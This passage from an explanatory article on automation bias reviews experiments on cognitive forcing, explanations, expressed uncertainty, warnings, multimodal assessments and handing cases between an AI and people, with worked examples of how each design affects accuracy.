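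Accountability can push overseers toward either accepting or overriding a tool's advice. According to Green, Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Staff have to explain disagreeing with the tool but not agreeing with it, which gives them a reason to go along with it, yet they still rejected many wrong scores. People may blame a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely learn of a needless detention, which could explain why judges' overrides so often led to detention.

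Overseeing an AI is harder when its errors are rare, because the overseer needs much better judgement to improve on it, as the formula shows, and has less reason to look closely. But frequent errors do not guarantee scrutiny. Detroit's police chief said his department's facial-recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, and officers there still made an arrest based on a false match. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, had read how often their AI was wrong and had practised with feedback, and they spent the most time on applications when its error rate was highest.

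## Which designs reduce over-reliance without losing good advice?

Researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance by changing when people see the AI's advice, what comes with it, and which cases are sent to a person. A worse AI might also keep staff alert, but few employers would choose one.

A design can reduce over-reliance simply by making people more reluctant to follow the AI, but then they also reject some of its right answers. Evaluating a design therefore requires measuring how much less often people follow wrong advice and how much less often they follow right advice. As with overrides, losing right advice does more damage the more accurate the AI is. If the AI is right on 80% of yes/no questions, a design that cuts the following of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and of right advice by 5 leaves accuracy unchanged. With more than two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice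 helps less, because people may pick another wrong answer.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to reason about the case. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives, and instead decide whether to follow it based on a general impression of its competence.

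They tested this with 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing from about ten options at each step. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a harmless one. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and others worked without AI. Three further designs forced people to think first:

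- They had to answer alone before seeing the suggestion, and could then change their answer.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for right advice are calculated from the other two columns and are approximate.

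| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing cut the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, and more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient despite it. But it seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between forcing and plain explanations, either in choosing the ingredient or in the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

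Both groups also did worse than the AI alone. People who pick the right ingredient 42% of the time should usually defer to an AI that does so 75% of the time, unless they can see that it has made a mistake. Participants sometimes could, for example when the AI left a visible heap of rice off its list. Forcing helped them notice such errors more often, but they still did worse on these cases than people who never saw the AI's suggestion.

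Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations, and they performed best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy in choosing which ingredient to remove by 21 points among these people and by 17 among the others, and both gains were significant. In the full task, the gain was significant only among people with a high need for cognition, which does not by itself show that the two groups' gains differed.

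Judge-advisor experiments also ask people for their own answer before showing them advice. If answering first acts as a forcing function, making people think before they accept advice, these experiments may understate how often people follow wrong advice at work. But Fogliato's re-arrest experiment suggests that the effect of answering first depends on the task.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing, where people may have to judge a plan for a text rather than a single answer. It warns that too much interruption can overload people and make them perform worse or trust the system less. A delay that is tolerable for 12 meals could become unbearable for a loan officer with 60 files a day, who might learn to type any first answer to see the advice.

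### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations were the original remedy for over-reliance because they were supposed to help people spot bad reasoning. The best-known evidence against them comes from Bansal's team, which tested them on people judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school questions. Explanations, even those written by humans, made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

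Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people check an AI's answer only if the benefit justifies the effort, since following the AI takes almost none. An explanation helps if it makes checking the answer take much less effort than solving the problem. On a law-school question, reading the AI's argument takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation saves little effort.

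They tested this account in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, as in Fok and Weld's example.

The highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small mazes, which they could easily solve alone. It clearly reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 by 50 squares. The estimate for medium mazes was also a reduction, but it was too uncertain to count as an effect. Accuracy in the largest mazes rose as well, so people gained more right answers by catching errors than they lost by becoming suspicious.

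The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it, people followed wrong advice about as often as they did with no explanation. In a series of choices about pay, participants gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlighted paths than for written ones. A larger bonus for right answers also reduced over-reliance, as the account predicts.

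In another version, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this followed a wrong answer, though the group had only 15 people, each of whom saw about three wrong paths. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to follow an AI they know is wrong. But a program that can colour the path after an illegal move has already detected the error and could reject the answer itself. The ordinary highlighted path is a better model for real systems, because it leaves a person to find a mistake the software has missed.

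Few tasks allow an explanation that lets people check the AI's answer. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, for example, a list of the words that influenced the verdict on a hotel review doesn't show whether the review is fake. Explanations probably help most with answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a calculation with its steps or a claim about a contract with the sentence that supports it.

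### Doubt, sources and contradictions in a chatbot's answer

A chatbot can also show users when to be careful by stating its uncertainty. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

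Expressing doubt helps only if a chatbot does it more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In an invented example, a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions and expresses doubt on 20. A reader ignores those 20 answers and gets 12 of the 20 questions right alone. If the chatbot was right on only 8 of them, the reader gains 4 correct answers. If it expressed doubt at random, it was right on about 16, and the reader loses 4. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's confidence was closer to the random case.

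People may also ignore the signal. In the meal experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

In a second experiment, published in 2025, Kim and colleagues varied what a chatbot's answer contained. Among the 308 participants, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal's study. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both results fit the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, because checking a link is easier than starting a search, and a reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject.

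Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, describe the result on contradictions as an exception. In other studies, showing people disagreements between AI outputs mostly changed how much they relied on the AI in general, whether it was right or wrong. Designers also can't add a contradiction to an answer in advance, but a system could generate several answers to the same question and show where they differ, rather than presenting one fluent version.

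### Warnings

A warning is the easiest intervention to add, and the EU's AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments on an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI suggested a diagnosis for the first 60 images. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which all had a 60-to-40 split with the same colour in the majority. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

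In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were right, and a third got no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

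| Experiment | What people read | With the AI's wrong advice | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are right | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

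Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error protects people better than stressing accuracy. The averages in their first experiment fit this conclusion, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% right" groups was far from significant. Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group without a figure, and only in the second half of the images with AI advice. In earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which the paper cites, people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations when given either figure than when given none, and the two wordings had the same effect.

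The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment but almost none in the third while the AI was giving advice. Both results are compatible with a modest effect. Their precision-weighted average is a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4. In the third experiment, warned people still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people without AI.

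People noticed that the AI made mistakes even without a warning. In the third experiment, more than 80% of both the warned and unwarned groups said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the group that got no figure made the most accurate estimate but followed the wrong advice most often. People needed to know where the AI went wrong, but neither kind of warning mentioned that its errors all fell on one kind of sample.

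On the other 50 images, people in every group with AI classified about 98% or 99% correctly, so the warnings caused almost no extra mistakes. But people without AI classified about 97% of those images correctly, so anyone who ignored the advice would have done almost as well. These experiments therefore can't show how often a warning would lead people who need the advice, as a loan officer or a radiologist might, to reject it when it's right.

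Catching errors early also matters because people who had worked with the AI kept repeating its mistake in the final phase, after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, unwarned people still made significantly more errors in this phase than people who had never had AI, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

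### Showing which evidence the advice rests on

Some AI systems combine several kinds of evidence, such as a scan and a patient's record, into one recommendation. Showing a separate assessment of each kind might help people see when the recommendation is unreliable. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details, and from both together. Three car experts supplied the correct answers.

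Each participant judged 16 cars. Everyone saw the overall recommendation, and some also saw the two separate assessments, written explanations, or both. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate assessments agreed.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
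| Overall recommendation only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |
| (Always following the AI) | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

With the fuller display, the share of right decisions, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. People followed right advice about 10 percentage points more often, but they also followed wrong advice about 8 points more often. Accuracy rose because three-quarters of the advice was right, so the increase doesn't show that the display taught people to use the AI better. By the same measure, someone who follows every recommendation without looking at any of the cars has the highest appropriate reliance in the table.

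Averaged over the groups with and without explanations, the separate assessments raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Explanations raised it by about 3 points, which was significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance.

When the separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details agreed, people who could see this followed right advice 80% of the time, compared with 71% when it was hidden. But they rejected wrong advice less often, 25% of the time compared with 37.5%. The agreement was not evidence that the recommendation was right, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or disagreed. The assessments also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. When the assessments disagreed, showing this had almost no effect, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba's participants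 often followed a panel less when one of its AIs disagreed with the others.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the AI's reliability. This would remove the false reassurance, but it would help people catch errors only if the AI is wrong more often when its assessments conflict. They designed their experiment so that conflict did not predict error, and they gave participants no feedback that could have shown whether it did.

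### Dividing the cases

With forcing, explanations and warnings, people judge the AI's advice on every case. Buçinca and colleagues proposed using their forcing designs only on the small share of cases where an interruption would probably improve the decision. A further step is to let the AI decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a person.

If all errors are equally bad, the AI should pass a case to a person when the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. If the person's time costs money, the expected saving from fewer errors must also exceed that cost. For example, if a wrong decision costs a bank €1,000 and a review costs €20, the person's chance of being right must be more than 2 percentage points higher than the AI's.

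In this invented example, a person and an AI are about equally accurate overall, but the AI's confidence shows where it is weak.

| Cases | Number | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is confident | 70 | 95% | 85% |
| AI is unsure | 30 | 50% | 70% |
| All | 100 | 81.5% | 80.5% |

If the AI decides the 70 cases it is confident about and a person decides the other 30, together they get 87.5 of the 100 right, 6 more than the AI alone. If the AI hands over 30 random cases instead, they get about 81, so the whole gain comes from choosing which cases to hand over.

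The gain from handing unsure cases to a person also depends on the person being better than the AI on those cases, not just on average. If those cases are hard for everyone and the person gets only 45% of them right, the total falls to 80, which is worse than letting the AI decide everything. Handing over cases would also have lowered accuracy in Xu and colleagues' test, because people alone did worse than GPT-5-mini even on the questions where it was least confident.

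People can also decide for themselves which cases to give to the AI, but this is harder. Suppose someone gets 95% of 60 easy cases and 50% of 40 hard ones right, for a total of 77, while the AI gets 80% of both kinds right. If the person hands over the 40 hard cases, the two together get 89 right. If the person can't tell which cases are hard and hands over 40 at random, they get about 78, which is slightly better than the person alone but worse than the AI's 80.

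Fügener and colleagues found this pattern in image-classification experiments published in 2022, in which people misjudged which images were hard for them. The researchers ruled out algorithm aversion as the cause. They call the missing ability metaknowledge, an accurate idea of what one knows. The AI, by contrast, improved its results by passing images on, even to people who were poor at the task. An AI may delegate better because researchers can compare its confidence with its past results and adjust that confidence, while people rarely get such a record of their own judgements.

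If people delegate badly because they misjudge their own ability, persuading them to trust the AI more will not solve the problem. Showing them how accurate they have been on each type of case might help, but only if they see enough cases with known answers. A bank could build such a record for its loan officers from loans that have ended, but not from applications it rejected.

If the AI passes on only the cases it is unsure about, there is also no check on the others. In the example, nobody would see the 3.5 errors the AI makes in the 70 cases it decides alone. Where a confident error could be disastrous, an organisation may want a person to look at every case, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, where at least one radiologist read each mammogram. Otherwise, it can ask a person who has not seen the AI's answers to judge a random sample of the cases the AI decided confidently. This would show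 whether the AI is still accurate enough to decide those cases alone, and whether people would do better on any of them.
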